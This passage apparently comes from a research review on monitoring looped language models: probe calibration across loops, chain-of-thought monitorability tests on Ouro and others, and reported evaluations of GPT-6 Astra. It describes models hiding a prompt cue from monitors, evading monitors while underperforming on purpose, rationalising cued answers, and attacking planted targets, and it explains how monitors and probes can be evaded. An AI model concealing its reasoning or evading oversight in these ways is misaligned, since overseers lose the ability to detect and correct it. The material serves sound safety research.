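Suppose a monitor reads Huginn after each of 32 loops and raises an alarm if any reading exceeds its threshold. Each threshold has a false-alarm rate of 1%. If the readings were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on an honest reply would be

$$1 - 0.99^{32} \approx 27.5\%$$

If all 32 readings were identical, the false-alarm rate would stay at 1%. It would reach its maximum of 32% only if no two loops gave a false alarm on the same reply. For Ouro's four loops, the rate would be 3.9% if false alarms were independent, 1% if the readings were identical, and at most 4%.

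Real readings should fall between independent and identical, and closer to identical on late loops. *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that the relative change in Huginn's attention key vectors between neighbouring loops fell from 0.54 to 0.014, so the last readings nearly repeat one another. Olszowiec and colleagues call a token settled if the last changes in its state are less than a quarter as large as the first. By this measure, 98–100% of tokens settled in the re-read models, including Huginn, and 93–96% in Ouro-2.6B, but only 10–19% in Ouro-1.4B. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* still gives a reason to expect some repetition in the Ouro family, because the most likely next token after loop 3 was already the final one in 92% of cases.

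An operator can record the highest of the 32 scores for each honest reply and set one threshold at the 99th percentile of these maxima. The false-alarm rate is then about 1% per reply however the loops are correlated, so the operator doesn't have to estimate the correlation. If the scores drift, the operator must first rescale them loop by loop, or the loop with the largest scores will determine nearly every maximum. The operator must also repeat the calibration for each loop count, because the maximum of 32 scores tends to be higher than the maximum of eight. A limit of 1% per reply may still be too loose for an agent that produces hundreds of replies.

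### The last loop, the mean, the maximum or learned weights

Rules set to the same false-alarm rate still differ in which lies they catch. This example assumes 32 loops and scores for honest replies that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A lie raises the score either by 3 on loop 10 alone or by 0.5 on every loop. The entries give the share of lies caught at a 1% false-alarm rate per reply. "Best weights" means a weighted sum whose weights are chosen knowing exactly how lies affect the scores.

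| Effect of a lie | Noise in different loops | Last loop | Mean | Maximum | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 on loop 10 | independent | 1% | 4% | 34% | 75% |
| +3 on loop 10 | identical | 1% | 1% | 75% | 100% |
| +0.5 on every loop | independent | 3% | 69% | 5% | 69% |
| +0.5 on every loop | identical | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% |

Averaging the scores works well when a weak signal lasts through all the loops and the noise varies between loops. Taking the maximum works better when the signal is strong but brief. If both signal and noise are the same on every loop, reading more than one loop doesn't help. The 100% in the second row comes from subtracting a neighbouring loop's score, which cancels the noise.

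Reading only the last loop is the simplest option and needs only one threshold. It also covers everything the model carries forward in readable form. But the last loop isn't always the easiest to read. Chen and colleagues found that probes on Ouro slowly got worse with more loops.

A learned combination can approach the last column, but it estimates its weights from examples and can overfit those examples. It also depends on the loops it was fitted on, so a combination that relies on loop 10 loses its signal if the model stops at loop 8. The mean and the maximum work with any number of readings.

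Evidence for combining readings is mixed. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared four kinds of probe, whose AUCs were within 0.05 of each other on the largest Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-3 models. On Kimi K3, the axial probe reached an AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.89 for the average of linear probes. The axial probe also read more tokens, so its higher AUC may not come from combining layers. For looped models, Olszowiec and colleagues found that a majority vote among the loops never improved next-token prediction. Using the earlier loops did not improve Kirin's probes for human preference either. Deception could differ if a model represented it only briefly, so the maximum is still worth testing.

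### A test of transfer between loop counts

A useful experiment would be to train a deception probe at some loop counts and test it at others. Huginn offers the widest range of loop counts. Researchers could train on runs of 4, 8 and 32 loops, then test on 6 and 16, inside that range, and on 2 and 64, outside it. For Ouro, they could train at two and four loops and test at one, three and six. They would need to report results inside and outside the training range separately, since a probe might work inside it but fail outside it.

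The experiment should compare the pooled, per-step and loop-conditioned probes described earlier. For a loop without its own per-step probe, the researchers could use the one from the nearest loop. At each held-out loop count, the researchers would measure detection at 1% false alarms per reply in three ways:

| Probe | Threshold | What a poor result would indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Drift in the scores, a change of direction, or both |
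| Unchanged | Reset on honest replies at the new loop count | The direction has changed or the signal is weaker |
| Retrained at the new loop count | Reset on honest replies at the new loop count | A linear probe can't read deception there |

The first row would also need the false-alarm rate that the old threshold actually produces, because a probe that flags every reply would catch every lie.

All replies to the same question should go in the same set, either training or test. Each probe also needs controls that show whether it reads anything the loops computed. One control is a probe on the input embeddings alone, which can match the real probe, as Fatima found in *When Depth Adds Nothing*. Another is a probe on the same architecture with untrained weights, as in *Inside the Loop*. A third is a classifier that reads only the text. In Kirin's main test of whether an answer would be correct,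 a fine-tuned text classifier had an AUC of 0.770 and the probe had 0.758. Shuffled labels are also worth testing, because Kirin's probes scored 33–42% with them where chance was 28%, for reasons Kirin couldn't identify.

Testing for hidden goals would allow an especially strict input control. Researchers could train one copy of Ouro to pursue goal A and another to pursue goal B, teach both to deny having any hidden goal, and ask each copy about both goals. Denying goal A would be a lie from the first copy and true from the second, and the reverse would hold for goal B. If both copies used the same wording, a classifier given only the text or only the identity of the copy should score 0.5. The researchers would have to confirm that each copy still pursues its goal at every loop count, and train the probe on other kinds of lie so that it couldn't memorise the four combinations of copy and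 goal.

The probe first has to work at full depth. If it doesn't, the released looped models may be too small for the experiment, and poor results at other loop counts would not be evidence of whether the probe transfers.

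## Experiments on monitoring: written reasoning against per-loop probes

Most capable models write out their reasoning before they act, so developers can already monitor them without probes. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitors that read this text far outperformed monitors that saw only a model's actions and final outputs, and longer reasoning was easier to monitor. The case for per-loop probes therefore depends on how much looping makes the text less useful for monitoring, and on whether the model's hidden states contain information that the text leaves out.

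Some loss would be unsurprising, since each extra loop adds computation without adding text. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a measure of how much step-by-step computation an architecture can do without showing it in text. Redwood describes the measure as an imperfect proxy, since some choices in later training can make written reasoning more or less readable without changing the measure's value. Researchers have to test a looped model to find out what its text reveals.

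### Scoring what the text reveals

Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), a different team from the one that developed SafeBridge, ran such a test in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*. They used a type of evaluation proposed by Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Monitoring Monitorability*. Researchers change the prompt in a way that influences the answer, then check whether a monitor can detect that influence in the text.

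The eight tasks come from the MonitorBench benchmark. In five of them, which cover logic, science, engineering, health and safety, the prompt gives the correct answer as the user's guess. In the other three, the prompt adds a fact that should affect the answer, such as the user's preference or new legal evidence. The guess or added fact is the cue. A second language model, Qwen3.8-27B, reads the written reasoning and flags it if the reasoning openly uses the cue to reach the answer.

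Flagging every answer would be the wrong standard, because the model sometimes succeeds without help. Let $p_0$ be the share of successful answers without the cue and $p_1$ the share with it. At least this fraction of the successes with the cue must be due to the cue:

$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

If the monitor flags a fraction $F$ of those successes, the monitorability score is

$$S = \min\left(\frac{F}{R},\ 1\right)$$

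Suppose a model answers a question correctly in one of four attempts without the cue and in all four with it. Then $R$ is 0.75, so a monitor should flag at least three of the four successes. If it flags two, $F$ is 0.5 and the score is 0.67, while flagging three or four gives a score of 1. The score does not penalise false alarms, so a monitor that flagged everything would also get 1. This matters less for comparing loop counts, because the same monitor read the answers at every count.

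The researchers also gave the models two kinds of instruction to hide the cue. In one, they told the model not to mention it. In the other, they warned the model that a monitor would flag any mention and told it to avoid detection.

### Ouro at four, six and eight loops

The table gives the scores of the two Thinking versions of Ouro, in percent. The last three columns are for prompts that included an instruction not to mention the cue.

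| Task | Ouro model | No instruction, 4 loops | No instruction, 8 loops | Told to conceal, 4 loops | Told to conceal, 6 loops | Told to conceal, 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 1.4B | 75.3 | 64.6 | 77.9 | 65.2 | 41.8 |
| | 2.6B | 73.2 | 71.0 | 73.6 | 79.3 | 57.9 |
| Science | 1.4B | 49.5 | 32.8 | 40.8 | 33.3 | 23.6 |
| | 2.6B | 66.2 | 50.0 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 43.8 |
| Engineering | 1.4B | 70.5 | 63.5 | 54.4 | 47.6 | 43.6 |
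| | 2.6B | 55.8 | 56.2 | 47.1 | 50.8 | 43.1 |
| Health | 1.4B | 36.1 | 58.8 | 39.4 | 54.7 | 59.3 |
| | 2.6B | 55.5 | 61.9 | 39.3 | 38.0 | 32.9 |
| Average of all eight | 1.4B | 71.0 | 68.8 | 63.4 | 62.0 | 57.5 |
| | 2.6B | 72.2 | 71.9 | 64.3 | 65.5 | 59.6 |

When the prompt told the smaller model to hide the cue, its text revealed less with eight loops than with four, and scores fell by 36 points on logic, 17 on science and 11 on engineering. When the prompt warned of a monitor, the drops were 10, 7 and 20 points. On the three tasks with an added fact, both models' scores stayed above 88% at every loop count.

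Wang and colleagues say the decline appears under instructions to conceal. That fits the larger model's logic scores, which hardly changed without such an instruction, but not the science scores, which fell by about 16 points for both models without one. The smaller model's text also became 20 points more revealing on health questions, so extra loops can make the text either more or less revealing.

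All of these changes occur beyond Ouro's full depth of four loops. The larger model's scores under concealment were slightly higher at six loops than at four on all three affected tasks, and fell only at eight. The researchers did not test two loops because the answers to some hard questions became too repetitive. The experiment therefore can't show whether the text becomes less revealing between two and four loops, the range operators are most likely to use.

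The largest drop is also based on few answers. The logic task started with 50 questions, and the researchers kept only those on which the cue helped at all three loop counts. The smaller model's logic scores match the fractions 53 of 68 answers at four loops and 28 of 67 at eight, which suggests that they are plain shares of flagged answers, not divided by $R$. If so, and if every answer were independent, the 36-point drop would have a 95% interval of about 21 to 52 points. Several of the answers belong to the same question, so the real uncertainty is larger. Some drop on this task still seems likely.

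### Why the text might reveal less

A monitor might find less because the model reasoned worse or wrote less. Wang and colleagues checked both explanations across 32 combinations of task, model and concealment instruction. Changes in the score had a rank correlation of −0.13 with changes in the success rate and 0.25 with changes in text length. Neither correlation differed significantly from zero, though 32 combinations are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. In the logic task with the largest drop, the smaller model's text grew slightly, from about 10,300 to 10,600 tokens.

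The written reasoning suggests that the model treats the cue differently as the number of loops changes. In one logic puzzle, the model had to match five students with five chapters. The prompt included the answer, presented as the user's guess, and a request for reasoning that looked independent. At four loops, the reasoning mentioned the guess 22 times and included the question of how to reach that answer without relying on it. At six loops, it mentioned the guess six times, mostly to check the model's work. At eight loops, it never mentioned the guess, and the model gave the same assignment of students to chapters.

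Most of the correct answers at eight loops probably depended on the cue. The smaller model solved 13% of the logic puzzles at eight loops without the cue, compared with 49% when it had the cue and an instruction to hide it. A monitor would be right not to flag an answer only if the model had solved the puzzle itself.

The final answers changed more than the reasoning did. On questions about a user's preference, with no instruction to conceal, a monitor that saw only the smaller model's final answer scored 46% at four loops and 3% at eight, while one that read the reasoning scored 100% at both. In an example the researchers selected, the final answer shrank from 156 tokens, including an explanation, to six tokens containing only the chosen letter. Anyone who compares loop counts using only final answers could mistake a change in answer style for a change in how openly the model reasons.

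### Looped models beside ordinary ones

Changing the loop count of a finished model isolates the effect of extra loops, but it can't show what happens when a developer chooses a looped design from the start. To study that, Wang and colleagues compared Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs 22 layers twice, with six ordinary models. Two had a similar number of parameters, two had a similar number of physical layers, and two had a similar total depth.

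| Instruction | Nanbeige4.2-3B, average score | Six ordinary models, range of average scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 66.1–76.9% |
| Not to mention the cue | 78.8% | 66.2–79.3% |
| To avoid a monitor | 95.2% | 79.1–93.5% |

The looped model's reasoning was at least as revealing as that of most of the other models, so the comparison gives no sign that looping always makes text less informative. However, it includes only one looped model, with two loops, and the seven models also differ in their training data and later training, which could easily hide a small effect.

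The warning about a monitor made all seven models easier to monitor, probably because some of them wrote about trying to hide the cue. A model can leave the cue out of its final answer and still describe its plan to do so in its reasoning. Ouro's average scores fell slightly under the same warning, so the warning doesn't reliably make models easier to monitor.

Nick Kuhn, evhu and Alek Westover gave a September 2026 forum post the less reassuring title *Deep recurrent models are less robustly CoT-monitorable than normal CoT models in a setting*. The title's claim covers only one setting, so it doesn't contradict the Nanbeige result. Wang and colleagues cite the post and *LoopRPT*, a 2026 paper by Tang, Jiang and colleagues on reinforcement pre-training for looped models, as early work that studies looping through post-training (the training that follows a model's initial training on large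 amounts of text).

Post-training could affect how much reasoning a model writes more than the loop count at inference does. Ouro learned to write its reasoning while running four loops, and adding four more at inference doesn't train it to write less. If developers trained a model with many loops and rewarded only correct answers, it might learn to do more of its reasoning in the loops and write less of it down. Varying the loop count of a released model wouldn't show whether training has this effect.

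Evidence from larger models supports part of this concern. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning and how well it can alter its reasoning on request, as indirect measures of monitorability. Better base models and some architecture changes raised the first, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could raise the second. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) counts looping among the changes that can increase what a model does without written steps.

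Neither measure directly shows what a monitor would miss. Inc. Russia reports that in some of the OpenAI study's tests, models with more control over their written reasoning were no better at evading monitors. Loops also don't automatically replace written reasoning. Without it, Huginn's accuracy on GSM8K stayed below 5% however many loops the model ran.

### When hidden tokens replace the text

Latent-token models such as CODI replace written reasoning with a few hidden steps. They add positions to the sequence instead of repeating layers at one position, so results on them don't transfer directly to looped models, but they are useful for comparing reading text with probing hidden states.

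Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, trained versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model to answer directly, to write out short reasoning, or to use hidden tokens. For the hidden tokens they used CODI and SIM-CoT, a variant that also trains a separate decoder to turn each hidden step into words. The tasks were grade-school mathematics and common-sense questions.

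Every prompt in the monitoring test contained the correct answer as a hint. The researchers also ran each question without the hint, and labelled an answer as relying on the hint if the model switched to the hinted answer when the hint was added. A monitor was given only the run with the hint and had to predict that label. Because every prompt contained a hint, a monitor that only detected hints would have an AUC of 0.5.

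The released models relied on the hint at very different rates, and some hardly used it. Ferreira and colleagues therefore trained each model further on examples that rewarded using it, and saved versions with a range of reliance rates. This made the models comparable, but it also meant that the researchers had partly taught the behaviour the monitors had to detect.

The table compares two monitors on datasets that neither had seen in training. One is a language model fine-tuned to read whatever text the monitored model produced. The other is a probe on the states of the answer tokens. The last column shows the change in the probe's AUC from the original common-sense dataset to the new one.

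| Type of reasoning | Mathematics, text monitor | Mathematics, probe | Common sense, text monitor | Common sense, probe | Probe's change on common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.88 | −0.06 |
| Written | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.76 | −0.05 |
| CODI | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.74 | −0.17 |
| SIM-CoT | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.53 | −0.25 |

The probe did better than the text monitor in seven of the eight comparisons, including both comparisons for the model that wrote out its reasoning. The exception was SIM-CoT on common-sense questions, where the probe was close to chance. A probe that works well on one dataset may therefore fail on another, and SIM-CoT has no written reasoning to monitor instead.

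Written reasoning was useful for monitoring mainly when it contradicted the answer. In mathematics, the answer disagreed with the last computed step in 79% of cases where the model relied on the hint and 4% of the others. For example, a model might calculate 60 and then give the hinted answer, 80. The signal was much weaker on common-sense questions, where the reasoning failed to mention the chosen option in 26% of cases where the model relied on the hint and 7% of the others. Reasoning on these questions was open-ended, so the model could write a plausible argument for the hinted option.

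To test this explanation, Ferreira and colleagues replaced the written reasoning in the hint-driven common-sense answers with reasoning from unrelated questions, so that it no longer matched the answers. The text monitor's AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.82. Science questions and logic puzzles may likewise differ in how easily a looped model can support an answer it took from the prompt, which would partly explain Ouro's uneven results.

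Turning the hidden tokens into words helped a text monitor in mathematics but not on common-sense questions. In mathematics, a monitor using the logit lens did about as well on the hidden-token models as on written reasoning. On common-sense questions, SIM-CoT's own decoder produced nearly the same uninformative phrase for every hidden step. Although the decoder was trained to put hidden steps into words, it gave the monitor no advantage over the logit lens.

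The probe succeeded even on the model with no intermediate reasoning, so much of its signal must be available when the model produces its answer. The probe may also have recognised questions that the model would have got wrong without the hint. Because the hint was always correct, these are nearly the same questions as those where it could change the answer. Anyone adapting the experiment to Ouro should check whether a probe on the question alone predicts the label. They should also test simpler probes for comparison, because this one combined all the layers and learned which tokens to weight most.

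### A perfect score that came from the prompt

Fatima tested probes on an actual looped model with 2.3 million parameters. She trained it further with Group Relative Policy Optimization, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt and makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The task's input contained a deliberate leak that the model could exploit to get the reward. She then used linear probes to read the model's state after every loop.

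All the probes had an AUC of 1.0. Without controls, a simple classifier would appear to detect the exploit perfectly at any depth, which would strongly support per-loop monitoring. The table gives the results for two control probes that Fatima specified in advance and for a single feature recording whether the input contained a leak.

| What the classifier reads | AUC |
|---|---|
| State after any loop, trained model | 1.0 |
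| State of the model before reinforcement learning | 1.0 |
| Input embedding, before any loop | 1.0 |
| One bit: whether the input contains a leak | 0.99 |

The model before reinforcement learning had not yet learned to exploit the leak, but its probe did just as well. The input embedding, the other control, contains no reasoning. Both controls show that the probes could have reached their perfect scores by recognising the leak in the prompt, without using anything the loops computed.

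Suppose half the prompts in a task contain the line "expected answer: 7", and a trained model copies the 7 whenever the line is there. Detecting that the model cheats is then the same classification as detecting the line. The state has to carry information about the prompt, so a probe can probably find the line after any loop. A re-read loop also receives a new copy of the prompt each time. The input probe already scores 1.0, so probes on the loops cannot improve on it.

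Fatima concludes that every study of probes on different loops should include a probe on the input. She limits the negative result to this architecture and to exploits visible in the input, and names three other classes of exploit where probing by loop should succeed. Loops may still hold extra information in other cases. In the graph puzzles of *Inside the Loop*, probes could follow the model's walk from node to node, while the same probes on an untrained model stayed close to chance.

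### A task that would test the loops

In a fair test, the probe must detect a property that depends on something the model computes. A simple version would put two markers in the prompt and train the model to exploit the reward only when exactly one is on.

| First marker | Second marker | Model exploits the reward |
|---|---|---|
| off | off | no |
| on | off | yes |
| off | on | yes |
| on | on | no |

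If the four combinations are equally common, any weighted sum of the two markers has an AUC of 0.5. For example, a sum that ranks "on, off" above "off, off" must rank "on, on" above "off, on" by the same amount. A linear probe on the embeddings of the two markers would therefore fail. If a probe's AUC rose from 0.5 before the loops to 0.9 after loop 3, the layers must have combined the markers during those loops.

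Even that wouldn't prove the probe had found the decision to cheat. A network with random weights can combine two inputs by chance, and a model may compute the combination without using it. The experiment would need Fatima's control on the model before reinforcement learning, and an untrained model. Patching could then test whether changing the state along the probe's direction changes the model's choice.

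Another design would put the same kind of cue in every prompt and base the label on whether removing the cue changes the answer, as in the experiment by Ferreira and colleagues. One could also run a single prompt many times with random sampling and compare the runs that cheat with those that don't. Both groups would then have the same prompt and, in Ouro, the same states at the end of it, so a probe could find a difference only after the model had begun to write. By then the written tokens would also differ, so the probe would have to be compared with a classifier that read only those tokens.

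The most direct test would use the answers that Wang and colleagues collected from Ouro. Researchers could fit a probe after each loop to predict whether an answer depended on the cue, then apply the probes to answers whose written reasoning never mentioned the cue. A high detection rate on those answers, well above that of an input probe, would show that probing the loops can recover some of what the text omits. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on a looped language model.

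### Could probes replace the text?

A reader of written reasoning doesn't have to know in advance what to look for. Suppose an agent told to fix a slow database writes that it could finish sooner by copying an administrator's password. A person reading this would notice the problem even if nobody had thought to test for it. A probe for deception might miss it, because the agent has not deceived anyone. A probe for password theft could catch it, but only if researchers had foreseen the problem and collected examples.

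A decoder such as the logit lens doesn't need a list of problems to look for, so supporters of per-loop monitoring could suggest reading its output after each loop for anything suspicious. But the output only ranks single tokens, which is a poor substitute for sentences. If "password" tops the ranking, for example, a monitor can't tell whether the model plans to steal the password or protect it. On Huginn, the rankings also depended heavily on the decoder and the layer. *Latent reasoning interpretability*, a short project on the same model, found its internal steps interpretable only some of the time.

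Developers could also train many probes, or one probe for a broad property such as hiding something from the user. More probes would cause more false alarms unless the operator raised their thresholds, as with readings from many loops. A broad probe would have the same problem as lie probes, where a direction that detects one kind of deception can score another kind lower than honest statements.

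Written reasoning also has practical advantages over probes. A monitor that reads English can work on a new model without retraining, whereas a probe must be trained for each model and sometimes for each loop. An outside auditor may be able to read a model's reasoning without access to its internal states. Investigators can also use a flagged sentence to decide what to check, but a probe score of 0.97 only gives them a reason to investigate.

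These advantages depend on the relevant facts appearing in the text. When the prompt told the smaller Ouro model not to mention the cue, the score on logic puzzles fell to 42% at eight loops, so the monitor missed many answers that relied on the cue. A probe doesn't depend on the model mentioning the cue. Ferreira and colleagues cite work by Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) in which probes on ordinary models detected answers swayed by a hint even when the reasoning never acknowledged the hint. For a looped model, the argument for probes is strongest on tasks that are too long for a few loops but short enough for many, because extra loops could remove the need to write intermediate steps on those tasks.

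Some looped models solve puzzles without passing through intermediate results that a linear probe can decode. A model could therefore stop writing its steps without leaving equivalent steps in its states. In that case, per-loop probes could still detect a simple property, such as reliance on a cue, but could not reconstruct the missing reasoning.

Training can also make both kinds of monitoring fail. If developers penalise a model whenever a monitor flags its reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks innocent. Ferreira and colleagues cite similar results for probes, in which researchers changed a model's states so that a probe no longer detected the behaviour it was meant to detect. They chose a probe that learns which tokens to weight partly because earlier work found that type harder to evade. Developers can reduce this risk for both text monitors and probes by keeping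 the monitor out of training, but then they can't use it to train the behaviour away.

Probes are therefore easier to defend as an addition to text monitoring than as a replacement for it. Their benefit depends on which cases they catch. Suppose a text monitor finds 42% of the answers that rely on a hidden cue and a probe finds 50%. If the probe finds everything that the text monitor does, the two together catch 50%. If they never find the same answer, they catch 92%. With independent detections the figure is

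$$1 - (1 - 0.42)(1 - 0.50) = 71\%$$

The probe's overall detection rate is the same in all three cases, so researchers need to report how often it detects answers that the text monitor misses. They also need to compare the two monitors together with the text monitor alone at the same false alarm rate. Two monitors that each flag 1% of honest answers may together flag up to 2%, and the text monitor alone might catch more than 42% if it were also allowed to flag 2%.

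Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor and is investigating activation monitoring, a general term for reading a model's internal states. According to Inc. Russia, researchers on OpenAI's later study also want to supplement checks of written reasoning with analysis of actions, results and internal processes.

Developers can also try to keep written reasoning informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for its mutual information with the model's output, which is how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about that output. The method uses neither labels nor a monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy a particular monitor. It improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become less informative through compression, training against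 a monitor, or fine-tuning on artificial documents.

On models whose reasoning nobody had damaged, the same training made both text monitors and probes better at predicting unsafe responses. Training a model to write more informative reasoning may therefore make its internal states easier to read too, at least at the positions where it writes. Developers of a looped model would have to test whether the improvement holds when the loop count changes, since refusal trained at full depth didn't always carry over to fewer loops.

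## What is known about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable widely deployed model, on 3 September 2026. Two days earlier, The Information had published *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*. According to Hashim (2026), *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development told The Information that OpenAI was using recurrent depth. If the source is right, the problems with probing and steering looped models already affect a leading commercial system.

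Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on social media that the depth of computation in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He neither confirmed nor denied looping. He called chain-of-thought monitoring fragile and said it was getting worse for reasons that don't depend on changes in architecture. When Hashim's publication asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it to the same post.

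Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, states as fact that part of Astra loops, and reports that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said they had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible. That would confirm looping, but Pachocki's post doesn't mention such a limit. Raschka, writing after the release, found no official confirmation. He considers looping highly likely, but points out that Pachocki's figure would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers.

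### What the depth figure means

Depth matters for monitoring because a transformer can do only a limited number of steps in a row before it produces a token. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that long chains of reasoning must therefore pass through the written text, where a monitor can read them. Pachocki was one of its authors, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*.

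The blog Astral Codex Ten defends modest looping by arguing that the danger lies in great depth, however a developer achieves it. In its example, a harmful plan takes 1,000 steps to work out. A model with a depth of 100 would have to write down intermediate results, whether its 100 steps come from separate layers or from a few repeated layers.

The argument works for written reasoning but not for probes. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth. If the blog's guess of 120 layers is right, Astra could have up to 240 execution steps, and many designs would fit within that limit.

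| Hypothetical design | Physical layers | Execution steps | Times layer 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 240 | 240 | 1 |
| Whole stack run twice | 120 | 240 | 2 |
| 20 entry layers, 40 shared layers run five times, 20 exit layers | 80 | 240 | 5 |

All three designs satisfy Pachocki's limit, but a probe for "layer 50" could read from one, two or five places, depending on the design. Because the limit allows at most 240 execution steps, a company with full access to the model could fit a separate probe at every step.

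### Reactions to the report

According to Hashim, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt responded that the report, if accurate, might describe the biggest setback yet for AI safety and security. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote before Pachocki's reply that, if the report was accurate, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that the technique was "potentially reckless". He noted that investigators had relied on written reasoning to reconstruct how OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face in July.

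Several of the experts Kahn cites were less worried about Astra itself than that, once one company loops a frontier model a little, others might copy it and loop much more. Pachocki's figure doesn't resolve this concern, because it describes present models and is not a commitment by OpenAI, let alone its competitors, to a maximum depth.

There are also practical limits on how far developers would take looping. As Astral Codex Ten explains, each extra loop adds to the compute needed for every token, so a model with a fixed compute budget can write fewer tokens. Models also learn to reason in words partly by imitating human text, which contains no examples of reasoning in vectors. Both limits could weaken if developers found loops that need less compute or better ways to train looped models.

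### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that models of Astra's class could evade chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions. The evidence for evasion comes mostly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. Astra was also harder to monitor in ordinary tests, where nobody asked it to hide anything.

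OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes those ordinary tests. A second model tries to work out what Astra did from its reasoning alone, its actions alone, or both. The score, called g-mean², is the product of two rates:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \mathrm{TPR} \times \mathrm{TNR}$$

TPR is the share of positive cases that the monitor flags, and TNR is the share of negative cases that it leaves unflagged. A monitor with a TPR of 80% and a TNR of 90% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

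At most lengths of reasoning, Astra's text revealed less than Sol's. Monitors that saw both reasoning and actions also did worse on Astra than on Sol, while monitors that saw only actions did better. In one sabotage task, both models leaked the same confidential figures, and Astra's leak was easier to spot because it used cruder hiding places, so some of the improvement in actions-only monitoring isn't reassuring.

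Much of the decline in the text came from shorter reasoning, including reasoning that was empty or nearly so. When OpenAI compared longer reasoning of equal length, the gap largely closed on three kinds of task but remained on two others. On those two, a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but the written reasoning justified them in a way that looked independent of the change. Ouro's reasoning changed in a similar way on the logic puzzle at eight loops, but ordinary models can also rationalise an answer, so the resemblance isn't evidence that Astra loops.

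The next table gives results from tests whose instructions restricted Astra's reasoning or told it to evade a monitor. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran two of them. AISI's time horizon is the time humans take to solve mathematics problems that a model solves with a 50% success rate.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys an instruction about its reasoning, OpenAI, 750–1,250 tokens | 16.1% | 60.9% |
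| Obeys an instruction about its reasoning, AISI | 48% | 93% |
| Monitor detects deliberate underperformance when the model tries to evade | nearly 100% | below 11% |
| Time horizon without written reasoning, AISI | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

The third row uses multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge and a monitor that reads only the reasoning. AISI warns that its estimate of Astra's time horizon may be too high if the problems appeared in the training data. AISI also did not test whether Astra actually evades monitors.

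In one test, Astra became harder to monitor without being told to hide its reasoning. OpenAI told it to attack a planted target and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning. Astra then wrote much less reasoning, and none in some successful attacks. A monitor that also had access to Astra's actions still caught every attack.

OpenAI asked Astra to solve mathematics problems secretly while doing programming work, choosing problems that normally take it 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. A monitor with full access always detected this. The result supports the argument about depth, that Astra still needs text for long reasoning and so the greater risk lies in harmful tasks it can complete without writing anything down.

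OpenAI says that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the models' written reasoning, so some of the drop could come from missed cases if Astra's reasoning reveals less. A separate test avoids this problem by counting attacks on a planted target. Sol attacked in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* argues that such results don't prove better alignment, and that OpenAI should claim only that Astra did better on the evaluations.

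### Why looping can't take all the blame

Astra differs from Sol in capability and training, and perhaps also in looping. To isolate the effect of looping, OpenAI would have to compare two models trained the same way, one looped and one not, or run Astra with different loop counts on the same tests, but it has published neither comparison.

Greater capability alone could explain some of Astra's shorter reasoning, since a better model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less. Raschka notes that GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, uses 80% more tokens than Sol for similar performance, and few people would conclude from this that Sol's design conceals its reasoning. Astra's longer time horizon could come from either a better base model or deeper computation, since both could let a model do more without writing.

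The time horizon rose almost ninefold, while Pachocki's limit allows only a modest increase in depth. That suggests other causes but doesn't prove them, because a few extra steps might be just enough to solve many problems that the model could not solve with fewer.

OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architecture doesn't explain Astra's greater control over its written reasoning. It found that this control increased during reinforcement learning, and a model's architecture normally stays the same during that stage. Still, a looped model might respond to this training differently from an ordinary one. OpenAI's statement also doesn't cover Astra's ability to work without writing or its tendency to leave evidence out, which are separate findings.

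Later in September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model. OpenAI says it used the same types of data and training for Sol as for Astra. Sol obeyed instructions about its reasoning in 23.2% of cases, far less often than Astra, and did not evade the monitor in the planted-target test. Unless OpenAI reveals whether each model loops, outsiders can't tell whether these differences come from architecture, size or something else.

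### The activation classifiers on Astra

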